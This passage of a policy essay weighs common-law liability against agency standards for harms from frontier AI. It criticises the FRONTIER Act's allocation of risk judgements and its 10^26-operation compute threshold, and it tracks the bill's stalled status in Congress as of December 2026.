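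The common law needs no definitions in advance, which is attractive while the science is changing. But judges usually develop it after someone has been hurt, so it suits frequent, moderate harms better than a single catastrophe. A company might also be unable to pay for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth. Agency standards can apply before anyone is hurt, but they need a competent agency, and the events of June gave the companies some reason to doubt they would get one.

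The FRONTIER Act is a sensible middle course in most respects, because it defines the harm in the statute and lets an official revise the technical requirements every year. But its sponsors seem to have assigned two decisions the wrong way round. They left the political judgement about acceptable risk to verifiers, and they barred a technical official from lowering the compute threshold, which is a technical number.

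Congress had enacted neither text by early December 2026. In September, the FRONTIER Act was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). That month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor. Bills that this Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027. If Obernolte and Trahan have to reintroduce their bill, they can reconsider its threshold of 10^26 operations, which they set more than four months before Anthropic disclosed how many of its models fall below it.
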